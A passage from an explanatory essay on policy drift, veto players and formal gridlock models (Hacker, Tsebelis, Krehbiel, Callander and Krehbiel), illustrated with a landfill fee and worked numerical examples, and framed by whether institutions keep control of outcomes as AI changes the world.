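# Policy drift: how unchanged rules come to have different effects, and whether institutions would keep control as AI changes the world

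## What policy drift is

Policy drift occurs when a policy's effects change because the world has changed and its rules have not. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of American social policy, and political scientists have since found drift in labour law, regulatory enforcement, infrastructure and education. Drift matters most where many people can block new laws, because blocking keeps a rule's text the same but doesn't stop its effects from changing. Artificial intelligence makes drift a more pressing concern. If AI changes economies and societies quickly, institutions that struggle to pass laws might keep control over what their rules do, or they might lose it without noticing.

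Suppose that in 1985 a state legislature decides to charge haulers $50 for every truckload of waste they bring to a public landfill. A typical truck carries five tonnes, so dumping costs $10 a tonne. Forty years later, trucks have grown and a typical load is twenty tonnes. Dumping now costs $2.50 a tonne, and even less after adjusting for inflation, although the legislature never voted to change the fee.

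The rule in this case is the charge of $50 a load. The outcome is what the rule produces, here the price of dumping a tonne of waste. The status quo is the rule in force together with the outcome it now produces, if nobody makes a new decision. Over forty years without a new decision, the charge has stayed the same while the price per tonne has fallen by three quarters. People usually speak of the status quo as something that doesn't change, which hides this kind of drift.

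To restore the price, both chambers of the legislature and the governor would have to agree on a new law. Each is a veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the policy. Suppose the lower chamber and the governor want $10 a tonne, while the upper chamber wants only $2. The upper chamber would reject any increase from the current price, and the other two would reject any cut. This situation, in which no change can win the agreement of every veto player, is called gridlock. The same would be true of any price between $2 and $10, a range that formal models call the gridlock interval.

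### What makes rules hard to change

The standard account of when this happens is Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). Scholars had been classifying systems as presidential or parliamentary, two-party or multiparty, and one-chamber or two-chamber. Tsebelis proposed counting veto players instead, which put all of these systems on one scale. A British-style single-party government has one veto player, while coalition governments, presidential systems and federal systems have several. He defined policy stability as the absence of potential for policy change, and argued that it increases with the number of veto players, the distance between their positions, and the internal unity of each.

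His reasoning depends on what he called the winset, the set of all proposals that could defeat the status quo. Veto players accept only what they prefer to the status quo, so the winset is the overlap between the sets of proposals each would accept. Adding a player can shrink that overlap but never enlarge it. Moving the players apart tends to shrink it too. Unity within a chamber also makes change harder. A chamber decides by majority, and if its members disagree, many different majorities can form, so a reformer can look for one that will accept her proposal. A disciplined chamber behaves more like a single person, with only one set of preferences to satisfy.

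Tsebelis declined to call policy stability good or bad, since whether people want a system that can act quickly depends on whether they like the status quo. He also saw that inaction does not always leave things as they were, and remarked that "default solution" would be a more fitting term than "status quo", though he kept using the latter. In a later restatement of the theory, he treated each new policy outcome as a departure from the status quo, an earlier outcome that the relevant actors must agree to leave. Drift does not fit this account, because the outcome changes without their agreement. His three conditions measure how hard it is to change a rule, not how much the outcome will change while the rule stays the same, so a country that scores very high on policy stability could still have outcomes that change a great deal.

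### How Hacker arrived at drift

Hacker came to this gap through a puzzle about the welfare state. In the 1990s researchers had looked for its decline and mostly failed to find it. The leading work was Paul Pierson's 1994 book, *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, on the attempts of British and American conservatives to cut social programmes. Pierson concluded that the basic structure of social policy had stayed comparatively stable, and he gave two good reasons. Cuts impose concentrated losses in return for diffuse gains, which is bad politics, and large programmes create constituencies well placed to defend them. The second is an instance of policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics.

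Hacker accepted much of this argument, including that most American programmes had resisted cuts. But he argued that Pierson and his followers missed two kinds of event because they looked only at formal rules and votes to change them. First, some changes happen without any change to the rules, as when front-line administrators make a benefit harder to get, or employers who receive tax breaks for providing health insurance reduce what they provide. Second, some of the most important decisions are refusals to change the rules. In the early 1990s, advocates of health care reform tried to extend coverage as private insurance shrank, and their opponents defeated them. A count of enacted cuts would not have included this defeat. Hacker compared the mistake to that of the pluralists of the 1950s, who judged who held power by who won open decisions. Their critics had replied that keeping a matter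 off the agenda is also an exercise of power.

Hacker therefore looked at effects, asking whether the programmes still protected people against the main risks of life. Protection can shrink because legislators change who qualifies, because the people who run a programme apply its rules differently, or because the risks themselves change. Only the first changes the text of the law. Americans' earnings had become less stable, divorce and single parenthood had become more common, and women had moved into paid work, while many of the programmes dated from a time when a family's risks came almost entirely from the job of a male breadwinner. He found that protection had become increasingly incomplete although most formal rules had stayed the same.

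Other scholars had noticed the mismatch between old programmes and new risks, but they tended to describe it as an outside shock that became political only when governments responded. Hacker argued that politics was involved earlier. When risks grow, opponents of the welfare state can get much of what they want by blocking updates, without repealing anything, and a system with many veto players makes blocking easy.

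### Drift, conversion, layering and revision

Hacker thought a policy could change in four ways, one of which is drift. He derived them by considering someone who dislikes a policy and must choose between working within it and replacing it. Her choice depends partly on the policy itself. She can turn it to new ends if the people who run it have wide discretion and its supporters are weak, but not if it consists of detailed formulas and has strong support, as public pensions do. Her choice also depends on how hard it is to pass a law, for which Hacker adopted Tsebelis's conditions. Combining the barriers to changing a policy from within and to replacing it gives a table of the four kinds of change.

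| | Hard to bend from within | Easy to bend from within |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass a new law | Drift: a stable policy has new effects because circumstances change. Example: the shrinking scope of protection in existing social programmes and private benefits | Conversion: people turn the existing policy to new purposes. Example: employers' restructuring of tax-subsidised workplace benefits |
| Easy to pass a new law | Layering: legislators add a new policy and leave the old one in place. Example: tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | Revision: legislators reform, replace or repeal the policy. Example: the welfare reform of 1996 |

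The examples fit the logic fairly well. Tax law let employers decide almost freely which benefits to offer and to whom, so they could change the system without going to Congress. Public pensions had too many defenders to dismantle, so when conservatives had enough votes to legislate, they added private accounts alongside them. Cash assistance for poor families had weak and divided supporters, and Congress overhauled it outright in 1996. Drift is the remaining option when people can neither change how a policy works from within nor pass new legislation.

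The table leaves out whether a policy's circumstances are changing, since both barriers concern what political actors can do. A policy that nobody can bend or replace will not drift if nothing it depends on changes. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) argues that drift depends on how sensitive a policy's effects are to its context, whether its design fosters updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Its example is the American federal minimum wage, a fixed dollar amount that loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. Indexation, which adjusts an amount automatically, usually to prices or wages, would remove that sensitivity. The landfill fee has the same kind of flaw. If the legislature had charged by weight in 1985, larger trucks would not have affected the price of a tonne.

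Drift and conversion are harder to separate than the table suggests. Hacker and colleagues give the Sherman Act of 1890 as a clear case of conversion. Congress passed it against business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts to reinterpret it to cover labour unions. Hacker's own textbook case of drift, in 2004, was a clause in a 1974 pensions law that exempted employers who financed their own health plans from state regulation. Firms rushed to set up such plans and then had only to keep Congress from revising the clause. This is drift because the context changed while the text stayed the same, but it also looks much like conversion because employers found a new use for an old provision. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) reserve "drift" for cases in which neither the rules nor their interpretation change, and concede that drift and conversion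 overlap in many cases.

### Does drift need someone to block the update?

The landfill fee of $2.50 a tonne could have come about in three ways. In the first, nobody ever compares the fee with the weight of the trucks. In the second, a budget officer reports the problem in 1995 and everyone agrees it is bad, but the legislature spends its session on schools. In the third, a bill to charge by weight reaches the upper chamber twice, and both times the haulers' association persuades the members to drop it. The text and the prices are the same in all three cases. Political scientists have disagreed about which of them count as drift, and the same disagreement appears within Hacker's own work.

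Hacker's 2004 definition of drift, a change in the operation or effect of a policy without a significant change in its structure, covers all of these cases. He allowed that drift may sometimes be "wholly inadvertent", though he thought much of it deliberate. In *Winner-Take-All Politics*, Hacker and Pierson (2010) added that people in politics must have recognised that alternatives existed, and that someone must have blocked the update. Only the haulers' victory clearly meets both conditions. The 2015 chapter uses a similar definition, in which rules are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Galvin and Hacker later loosened the definition again, writing that active blocking is not necessary because legislators may lack a large enough coalition or may give other matters priority. Under this definition, the session spent on schools counts as drift again.

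The case in which nobody noticed the change is harder to classify. Galvin and Hacker list four core features of drift: the policy stays in place and keeps its authority, its effects change, the new effects create new problems, and all this is likely to be gradual and relatively hidden. A change that nobody has noticed can have all four. But they also describe drift as a "substantial and recognizable" change, and by "problems" they mean conditions that a substantial number of politically relevant people regard as adverse. On a strict reading, a falling fee that troubled nobody would not yet be drift. They keep the older requirement, that someone purposefully rejected realistic alternatives, in a footnote among characteristics they call more methodological. Researchers look for such a rejection when they want to demonstrate drift, but it is no longer part of the definition.

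The strict definition has two advantages. It ties drift to power, because it covers only cases where someone wanted the outcome to change and used a veto to let it. It also keeps the term from covering every old law, since almost any rule that has stood for forty years has somewhat different effects from those it had at first. But drift in this sense is hard to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, remark that Hacker's concept "sets a high bar for empirical scholarship", because it draws attention to inaction that is difficult to see. A definition that requires intent can also lead researchers to assume it. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, reads drift as intentional non-adaptation and makes a related objection to typologies like Hacker's, which he thinks tacitly assume that institutions change because powerful elites deliberately subvert them.

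The broad definition of policy drift is better for a question about control. It covers any change in a policy's effects that occurs because circumstances changed and nobody formally updated the rules. The strict definition also requires that someone blocked an update, so it excludes a legislature that never noticed the change, even though that legislature has lost more control than the one the haulers defeated. Under the broad definition, blocking is a possible cause of drift that has to be established case by case.

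### Drift from what?

The word "drift" suggests that a policy has a fixed point to move away from, as a boat has a mooring. Hacker wrote of a gap between a policy's original aims and new realities, and he defended the comparison by arguing that welfare states embody aims as well as means. But laws are usually compromises between people with different aims. Some of the legislators of 1985 may have wanted the charge on each truck to discourage dumping. Others may have wanted haulers to pay for wear on the landfill's access road, and for them charging for each truck was the whole point. If as many trucks arrive now as then, revenue has not changed, and judged by that second aim, the policy has not drifted.

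Capoccia raises a version of this difficulty for gradual institutional change in general. Whether such a change has transformed an institution or only adjusted it depends on how one understands the institution's inner logic, and scholars often have no agreed account of that. The classification can then become a matter of definition. Hacker also warned against assuming that welfare states should naturally adjust to new risks, or that every gap between risks and benefits is deliberate.

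The objection holds against anyone who infers from a policy's changed effects that someone betrayed it. It is weaker against the claim that the effects changed. The price of dumping a tonne fell from $10 to $2.50 whatever anybody intended. The baseline for that comparison is the outcome at the last decision, so it requires no theory of the policy's purpose. An account of drift still has to choose which effect to measure and state that choice. Drift defined this way also has no built-in political direction. Of the four policies Galvin and Hacker examine, labour law and health care drifted towards narrower scope, while welfare and disability insurance expanded.

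### Bureaucratic drift is something else

Political scientists use a similar phrase, bureaucratic drift, for cases in which officials who carry out a law depart from what the legislators who passed it wanted. If the landfill's managers began to count two trucks arriving together as one load, that would be bureaucratic drift. In policy drift, they charge $50 for every load, as the legislature told them to, and the price per tonne still falls. Hacker touches on bureaucratic drift when he discusses front-line discretion. He borrowed the term "bureaucratic disentitlement" for cutbacks that result from administrators' decisions, and in his table he places such changes closer to conversion than to policy drift.

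Guarding against one of these problems can make the other more likely. A legislature that distrusts its officials will write tight rules that leave them little discretion. Hacker's table classes policies with little discretion as likely to drift, because nobody inside the programme can adjust them when circumstances change. Loose rules let officials make those adjustments, but also let them depart from what the legislature intended.

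### A test of control

Control over outcomes is the ability of authorised decision-makers to notice that an outcome has changed, agree on a correction in time, and make the correction hold. If an outcome happens to change in a way everyone likes, the institution has been lucky, which doesn't show that it has control. A legislature keeps control if it sees the change, debates it and agrees to leave the outcome where it is, but not if it deadlocks, even if the member who blocks the correction prefers the new outcome.

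Galvin and Hacker describe drift as typically slow and obscure, driven by things like population growth and the cost of living, and they warn that people may recognise it only when it is well advanced. Voters seldom lead the response, because to be angry about drift they would have to follow a contestable argument about what would have happened if the legislature had acted. Organised groups and well-placed politicians usually lead it instead.

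Tsebelis's conditions apply to reaching agreement, but timing matters too. Delay can make reform harder, since by the time drift is visible its beneficiaries may have grown powerful and other policies may have filled the same area. Delay can also make reform easier. Galvin and Hacker note that as the status quo gets worse for more of the veto players, it may move out of the gridlock interval, so that reform becomes possible without an election changing the legislature's membership. Fast change of the kind people expect from AI could both help and hinder reform. A price that collapses in a year is easier to notice than one that falls slowly over forty, but it leaves less time to pass a law.

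The correction also has to last. People whom drift has hurt often cannot change the policy, so they turn to the states, the courts or the executive. Galvin and Hacker rightly call the results second-best. Executive orders reach only the executive branch, court injunctions are usually temporary, and states differ widely in what they are able and willing to do. Even a new law can be a temporary fix. Raising the landfill fee to $200 a load would bring the price back to $10 a tonne, but the price per tonne would fall again as trucks got larger. Charging by weight would prevent that, although inflation would still erode the fee's real value.

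## Formal models of blocking: how far outcomes can move before a law passes

When heavier trucks lowered the price of dumping at the landfill, legislators who disliked the lower price had no bill to vote against. Researchers can use mathematical models of legislatures to calculate how far an outcome can move in this way before the members agree to correct it. The distance depends mostly on how much the veto players' preferences differ and how fast the world is changing.

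### Harm that needs no new law

Rae (1975) raised the problem in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, almost thirty years before Hacker wrote about drift. He attacked an old ideal in liberal thought, that a government should act only with everyone's consent. Supporters of this ideal reason that if each person can veto any new policy, no policy can hurt anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Rae objected that people also harm one another privately, and that a government does nothing to stop them if its policy doesn't change.

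Suppose a town allows smoking chimneys because nobody in it burns much coal. Then a factory opens and fills the streets with smoke. Every resident can veto new laws, but so can the factory's owner, who blocks any limit on smoke. Requiring unanimous consent protects the residents only from new decisions, so the rule they were content with before the factory came stays in place and now harms them. This problem, in which the same policy leaves people worse off as circumstances change, is known as utility drift.

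One could try to repair the rule by requiring everyone's consent to keep a policy as well as to change it. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) quotes Rae's objection that people might then refuse to do either. But the factory must either be allowed to emit smoke or not, so they cannot refuse both. On Rae's reading, the economist Knut Wicksell came close to this repair in 1896, with a scheme under which public spending needed unanimous consent to continue as well as to grow. Rae mentioned an Indiana congressman named Landgrebe, who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in one two-year Congress. Under Wicksell's scheme, one such member could have shut down most of the American government.

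Goodin and List proved that no rule for voting between two options can do all three of these things: give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and avoid ties whenever one option has more votes. Legislatures with vetoes usually give up treating the options alike, so one option, in practice the text of the existing rule, stays in place unless a large majority replaces it. The proof treats this default as fixed, but a real rule's effects can change while its text stays the same. For example, if inflation has eroded a charge of $10 a tonne set in 1985, a legislator who voted for it would need a supermajority to restore its original value.

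Gordon Tullock was one of Rae's targets. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, he and James Buchanan had argued that unanimity reduces the net costs that other people impose on an individual to zero. They applied this to the smoking chimney. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to prevent, the residents can pay the owner to install a filter, and everyone will agree. If no such deal is possible, the harm is "only apparent and not real". In his reply, *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, Tullock (1975) added that most market transactions have trivial effects on outsiders, so markets come close to an arrangement that nobody could improve without hurting someone.

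Buchanan and Tullock openly assumed that organising the deal over the filter costs nothing. In fact, thousands of residents would have to find one another, agree on their shares and stop anyone from letting the rest pay. It is also not safe to assume that private harm will be rare. Rae calculated that if each of a thousand citizens has an independent one per cent chance of being harmed, there is practically no chance that all of them escape (about one in 23,000). Even when the deal works, the residents pay for clean air that they used to have for nothing. Someone who benefits from drift and holds a veto can likewise demand payment for lifting the veto.

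### The gridlock interval

Most legislatures don't require unanimity, so whether a bill passes depends on the legislator whose vote completes the required majority, called the pivot. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. If the senators were lined up by their political views from left to right, a bill to move policy left would need the vote of the sixtieth senator from the left, and a bill to move it right would need the sixtieth from the right. The president's veto, which two thirds of each chamber can override, creates another pivot.

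Keith Krehbiel built a theory of gridlock on this idea in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He wanted to explain why gridlock in Washington is common but not constant, and why the bills that pass usually have support from both parties and more than a bare majority. According to Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, he thought the pivots' positions explained this better than whether one party held both Congress and the presidency. New presidents enjoy a burst of legislation because an election moves the pivots, leaving some old policies without a pivot to defend them. Gridlock returns after Congress has dealt with those policies.

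In that model policies and outcomes are the same thing, so nothing can drift. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, separated them with a simple equation:

*x* = *p* + ω

Here the legislature chooses the policy *p* but not the state of the world ω, and *x* is the outcome. If ω rises by 1 and nobody changes *p*, the outcome rises by 1. The landfill fee fits the equation on a logarithmic scale, since the price per tonne is the fee divided by the load. Callander and Krehbiel avoid the term "status quo" because in a changing world it would mean different things at different stages.

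Three legislators matter in the model. The median, M, proposes laws, which pass only if a left pivot, L, and a right pivot, R, both accept them. Their ideal outcomes are *m*, *l* and *r*, and each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal.

The gridlock interval runs from *l* to *r*. Any move inside it takes the outcome further from one of the pivots, who refuses. If the current outcome, *x*, is to the right of *r*, all three legislators want to move it left. R prefers outcomes closer to her ideal, so she will accept anything up to the mirror image of *x* on the other side of her ideal, 2*r* − *x*. M proposes the point closest to her own ideal that R will accept, so the new outcome is *m* or 2*r* − *x*, whichever is larger. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the outcome is to the left of *l*.

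### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Callander and Krehbiel. I also assume that legislators consider only the present. Higher numbers on the scale mean that a regulation places a lighter burden on business. L's ideal is −1, M's is 0 and R's is 1. The policy is 0.5 and ω starts at zero, so the outcome is also 0.5.

First, the world shifts by 0.4, perhaps because firms find cheaper ways to comply, and the outcome becomes 0.9. L and M want to undo the change, but it has brought the outcome closer to R's ideal, so R vetoes any correction and no law passes.

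If the shift is 1 instead, the outcome becomes 1.5, which is too lax even for R. She will accept anything between 0.5 and 1.5, so M proposes 0.5, which the legislature achieves by cutting the policy to −0.5. This restores the original outcome only by coincidence. If the outcome had started at 0.2, the same shift would have moved it to 1.2, and a law would have brought it back only to 0.8.

A shift of 2 takes the outcome to 2.5. R dislikes that outcome enough to accept anything down to −0.5, so M can have her ideal of 0. The median legislator ends up better off than before the shift. In this example, the legislature fully corrects a large shift but leaves a small one in place.

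The results change if the pivots are further apart, at −3 and 3.

| Shift in the world | Outcome if no law passes | Final outcome, pivots at −1 and 1 | Final outcome, pivots at −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 (no law) | 0.9 (no law) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (no law) |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 (no law) |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the wider pivots, a shift of 2 goes uncorrected, although M and L both want to reverse it. By Tsebelis's measure, the second legislature has greater policy stability, but its outcomes can move over a range three times as wide.

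### Slow drift and fast drift

Real circumstances often keep moving in one direction. Suppose the pivots are at −1 and 1, as before, and the world moves the outcome by 0.1 a year. The outcome climbs from 0.5 to 1 in five years, and no law passes, because R likes each step. In the sixth year it reaches 1.1. R will now accept a cut, but only to 0.9. Two years later the outcome is back at 1.1, and the legislature makes the same small cut again.

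The outcome stays between 0.9 and 1.1 for as long as the drift continues. That is roughly R's ideal, and twice as far from the median's ideal as the outcome was at the start. R never has to propose anything, much like the opponents of the welfare state whom Hacker described. If the world had moved the other way, the outcome would have settled near −1 and L would have won. The direction of the drift, which nobody votes on, decides which veto player gets her way. The legislature still passes a law every second year, each with both pivots in favour, so anyone who judged its control by counting laws would think it was doing well.

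Now suppose the world moves the outcome by 1 a year and a law takes three years to pass. If the legislators start work at once, the outcome goes from 0.5 to 3.5 before the law takes effect. But R has no reason to start at once if she considers only the present, because at first the outcome is moving towards her ideal. If the legislators start only when the outcome passes 1, it reaches 4 before the law takes effect. R then accepts a cut to 0. A year later the outcome passes 1 again, and three years after that it is back at 4. Over the cycle, the outcome averages 2 and is outside the gridlock interval three quarters of the time.

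This also assumes that the drafters write the law for the conditions that will exist when it takes effect. If they write a law that would have produced an outcome of 0 under the conditions when they began, the outcome three years later will be 3.

The same three-year delay does little harm when drift is slow. At 0.1 a year, the outcome would reach only 1.3 before a law corrected it. The outcome moves past the pivot by the speed of the drift multiplied by the time a law takes. With slow drift, the problem is that R gains and refuses to act. With fast drift, even R suffers, since the outcome at its worst is 3 away from her ideal. Everyone soon agrees to act, but the law comes too late. Faster drift therefore makes agreement easier, but in this example it leaves the legislature with less control over the outcome.

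Moving the pivots further apart makes both problems worse. With pivots at −3 and 3, slow drift continues for 25 years before R accepts any correction, and the outcome then stays near 3. With fast drift, the outcome reaches 6.

### A promise the pivots can't keep

Callander and Krehbiel show why an advance agreement to adjust the policy fails, even though every legislator can see that the world will change. Their model has two periods, between which the world shifts by γ, up or down with equal probability. If no law passes, this uncertainty lowers every legislator's expected utility by γ², whatever her ideal outcome.

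With the earlier numbers and a shift of 0.4, R's loss without drift would be 0.25, the square of her distance from the outcome of 0.5. With drift, the outcome will be either 0.9 or 0.1, and her expected loss is 0.41. L's expected loss rises by the same 0.16, from 2.25 to 2.41. Before the shift, both pivots would therefore gain from a promise to cancel it. But once the world moves, the change benefits one of them, R if it moves up and L if it moves down, and that pivot will veto the adjustment. Neither can commit beforehand not to veto, so the policy stays where it is and the outcome moves. As a remedy, Callander and Krehbiel propose delegating the adjustment to an agency.

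The promise is attractive only when nobody knows which way the world will move, and often people do know. Prices nearly always rise, so employers who want a low minimum wage can expect a fixed dollar amount to drift in their favour. Similarly, if R knew that the shift would be upwards, her loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.01 and she would have no reason to promise anything.

### Why looking ahead can deepen gridlock

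In Callander and Krehbiel's model, foresight makes no difference if circumstances stay fixed, because a policy inside the gridlock interval stays there however many periods follow. Foresight matters when circumstances can change and today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that bargaining under these conditions sharpens conflict and makes outcomes respond less to the environment. Even people with very similar preferences can behave as though they were far apart, and if they are patient enough, bargaining can stop altogether.

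Their model was published in 2016, and *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning behind it. The less enthusiastic legislator decides whether a new policy is adopted. If she agrees to it, she gives up her power over it, because the more enthusiastic legislator then decides whether it is repealed.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. An eager legislator and a cautious one must both agree to a regulation. This year it would be worth 2 to the eager legislator and 1 to the cautious one. Next year there is an even chance that conditions will change. If they do, the regulation will be worth −3 to the cautious legislator but still 0.3 to the eager one, who will therefore veto repeal.

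If the cautious legislator considers only this year, she votes yes and gains 1. If she looks ahead, voting yes gives her 1 this year, plus a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 50% chance of losing 3 next year, for an expected total of 0. If she votes no, she can still vote yes next year if conditions hold, which is worth 0.5. So she votes no, although both legislators would benefit from the regulation today.

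In this way, a default can survive even when everyone would prefer something else for now. Drift may also go uncorrected because a legislator refuses a correction she wants, doubting that she could ever undo it. But foresight can help. In the fast-drift example, R would do better to start on a bill early, because she could see that the outcome was about to pass her ideal and keep going.

### Clumsy rules are easier to pass

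Austen-Smith and colleagues then let legislators in the model also choose how to intervene, by adding a second policy that was worse for everyone in all circumstances. They found that legislators sometimes choose the worse policy because it is easier to repeal.

Suppose there is a clumsy version of the regulation, worth 0.5 less to each legislator whatever happens, and that next year they can only keep it or repeal it. If conditions turn, even the eager legislator would lose 0.2 by keeping it, so she agrees to repeal. For the cautious legislator, voting yes is worth 0.5 this year plus a half chance of another 0.5, or 0.75, compared with 0.5 from waiting. The eager legislator expects 2.25 from the clumsy version and only 1 from waiting. Both therefore vote for it, and both are better off than if it had not been available.

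The effect depends on how much the legislators disagree. If their views are close, they will probably agree on when to repeal a good policy, so they don't need a clumsy one. If their views are very far apart, they will disagree about repealing either. Clumsy rules are most attractive when disagreement is moderate, and when conditions are volatile, because legislators are then more likely to want repeal.

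Austen-Smith and colleagues think this may explain why governments so often regulate emissions with technology standards when most economists would prefer a tax. They quote a conservative commentator who feared in 2008 that a carbon tax would be "a one-way door". They also suggest that the complexity of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial regulation law passed after the 2007–2008 crisis, made it acceptable to members of Congress who expected to dismantle it later. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted 233 to 186 for a bill to undo significant parts of it. The vote fits the theory, but the bill never became law, so it is weak evidence that clumsy rules are easy to repeal. These cases are illustrations, and each has other plausible explanations, such as industry lobbying.

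If the theory is right, an efficient rule may be more prone to drift than an inefficient one. As circumstances change, an efficient rule is more likely to still suit someone who holds a veto, and one veto is enough to block a correction.

### A laboratory test

Salvatore Nunnari tested a related model in a laboratory experiment, in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021). In his game, a committee repeatedly divides a fixed sum, and one member has a veto. Each division stays in force until the committee agrees on another. In theory, the veto player eventually gets almost everything, whatever the initial division, although this takes longer if the members are patient. The players' behaviour supported the main predictions.

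The experiment is evidence that a veto becomes more valuable when each agreement serves as the next default. It isn't evidence about drift, because the sum stayed the same and the division changed only when the committee voted to change it. To test drift, an experimenter would have to change the value of the existing division between votes and see whether the committee restored the original value.

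### What the models take for granted

Everyone in Callander and Krehbiel's model sees the shift in the world before voting and agrees on its size. So the model can show whether legislators would agree on a correction, but not whether they would realise they needed one. In the example with wide pivots, the outcome drifts slowly for 25 years, which would give real legislators plenty of time to lose track of where it began.

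Callander and Krehbiel also keep each legislator's ideal outcome fixed. Dziuda and Loeper let preferences vary with circumstances, but not because people have grown used to an earlier policy. In practice, drift may change legislators' preferences as well as outcomes. A median legislator who has lived with an outcome of 1 for a decade may come to see it as normal and stop asking for 0.

Another assumption is that the pivots keep their powers whatever happens to the outcome. But firms that profit from a lax regulation can spend some of that money on electing legislators who want to keep it lax, which would move the pivots. AI could make this assumption even less realistic if it shifted power away from legislatures altogether.

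Finally, the legislature in the model can always reverse the outcome. A single law can move it from 4 back to 0, and the years spent at 4 have no lasting effect. But a landfill that filled up because dumping was cheap stays full after the legislature raises the fee.

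## Formal models of repair: delegation, decay and bargaining

In Callander and Krehbiel's model, legislators can't keep a promise to offset the next change in the world, but they can delegate that task to an agency before the change happens. How much drift the agency removes depends partly on who writes the bill that empowers it. It also matters whether the change helps some legislators or hurts them all, and whether anyone can win power by leaving the damage unrepaired.

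### Agreeing to let someone else adjust

A law in this model can either fix the policy exactly or set a range from which an agency chooses. If the world never changed, legislators would gain nothing by setting a range, because they could predict the agency's choice and, if they liked it, write it into the law themselves. When the world does change, the agency is useful because it can act without the pivots' consent. In most theories of delegation, politicians hand over power because officials know more than they do, but here everyone sees the shift when it comes and knows what would offset it.

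In the earlier example, the pivots L and R are at −1 and 1, the median M is at 0, the policy is 0.5, and a shift of 0.4 is coming, equally likely to be up or down. (The numbers are illustrative, and the arithmetic isn't Callander and Krehbiel's.) If an agency's ideal outcome is 0.5 and the law lets it choose any policy, it will cut the policy to 0.1 after an upward shift or raise it to 0.9 after a downward one, keeping the outcome at 0.5.

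Delegating to the agency spares each of the three legislators the 0.16 she would otherwise expect to lose from the uncertainty. The benefit is the same for everyone because the agency removes the variation in outcomes without changing their average. So legislators who couldn't agree on any new policy can all vote to delegate.

The legislators also can't easily take back the power they delegated. Once the world has moved up, R would like to dismiss the agency and get an outcome of 0.9, but L and M would refuse. Once it has moved down, L would like to dismiss the agency, but R would refuse. Callander and Krehbiel call this protection a "supermajority bunker", because the vetoes that stop legislators from correcting drift also stop them from dismissing the agency that corrects it for them.

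With these numbers, the legislators would give full discretion only to an agency whose ideal outcome is between about 0.43 and 0.53. R would reject an agency with a lower ideal outcome, and L would reject one with a higher ideal outcome. An agency whose ideal outcome was the same as the median's, at 0, would get no power.

In an interview with Andrews (2015), *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*, Callander drew a more optimistic lesson from the model than the one in the paper. He said that politicians who disagree about whether the top tax rate should be 39% or 33% can still agree that they want to smooth the impact of taxes as the economy rises and falls. He called delegation a "self-correcting mechanism" that the Founders never anticipated.

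### What the agenda setter takes

The legislators above chose between a free hand and no delegation. If the law can also limit the agency's choices, M can use the limits to get more for herself. R's alternative to M's bill is drift, with an expected loss of 0.41 after the shift. An agency with a free hand would cut that loss to 0.25. M can therefore make the bill worse for R until R's expected loss rises to 0.41, and R will still vote for it.

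M does this by forbidding any policy above about 0.645, a cap given by Callander and Krehbiel's formula. If the world moves up, the cap makes no difference, because the agency wants to lower the policy anyway. If the world moves down, the agency wants a policy of 0.9 but is limited to 0.645, and the outcome falls to about 0.245, which is closer to M's ideal.

| Expected loss after the shift | No agency | Agency with a free hand | Agency with M's cap |
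|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2.41 | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| M | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| R | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

R gains nothing from the deal, and the agency offsets only about a third of a downward shift. Callander and Krehbiel find that smoothing is usually incomplete. When M's ideal is some distance from the current policy, as it is here, she leaves only one possible agency unconstrained, the one that R would barely accept without limits on its discretion. In this example, that agency's ideal is about 0.43. M would do better with it than with the one she has capped, because a steady outcome is worth more to her than an occasional move in her direction. But the model treats the agency's ideal as given, so she can only limit the agency's discretion.

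Real legislatures may restrict their agencies less than this. Callander and Krehbiel cite the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who argued in 2003 that nearly all delegation in the United States, Britain and France had become unconstrained, with courts intervening only as a last resort. If he was right, agencies smoothed more drift than the formula implies, at least until American courts began to interpret agencies' powers more narrowly.

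### Change that hurts everyone

Congress has passed more than 20,000 statutes since 1789, and it still passes several hundred in each two-year term. If no policy inside the gridlock interval can change, Congress should be running out of policies it can change. Elections don't explain very well why it keeps legislating, because they usually move the pivots only a little. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, propose that the need for new laws also comes from policy decay, in which changes in the world keep making existing policies work less well for everybody.

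When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, the existing traffic rules were inadequate, and thousands of children died. Nobody wanted this, and all sides agreed that the law had to change, although the new laws favoured drivers over pedestrians. The drift of the minimum wage is different because employers gain roughly what low-paid workers lose.

In the model, each policy has a quality as well as a position between left and right. A legislator's loss is the squared distance between her preferred position and the policy's, plus any quality the policy has lost. One player, the proposer, writes bills, and another, the voter, accepts or rejects them.

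Suppose the voter's ideal is 0, the proposer's is 1, and the policy starts at 0. In the basic gridlock model it would stay there for ever. Now let decay cost both players 0.16. The proposer could offer to repair the policy and leave its position alone. Instead she offers a repaired policy at 0.4. The voter accepts, because a policy 0.4 from her ideal costs her 0.16, exactly what the decay would have cost. Another 0.16 of decay takes the policy to 0.57, and the seventh instalment takes it all the way to 1. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

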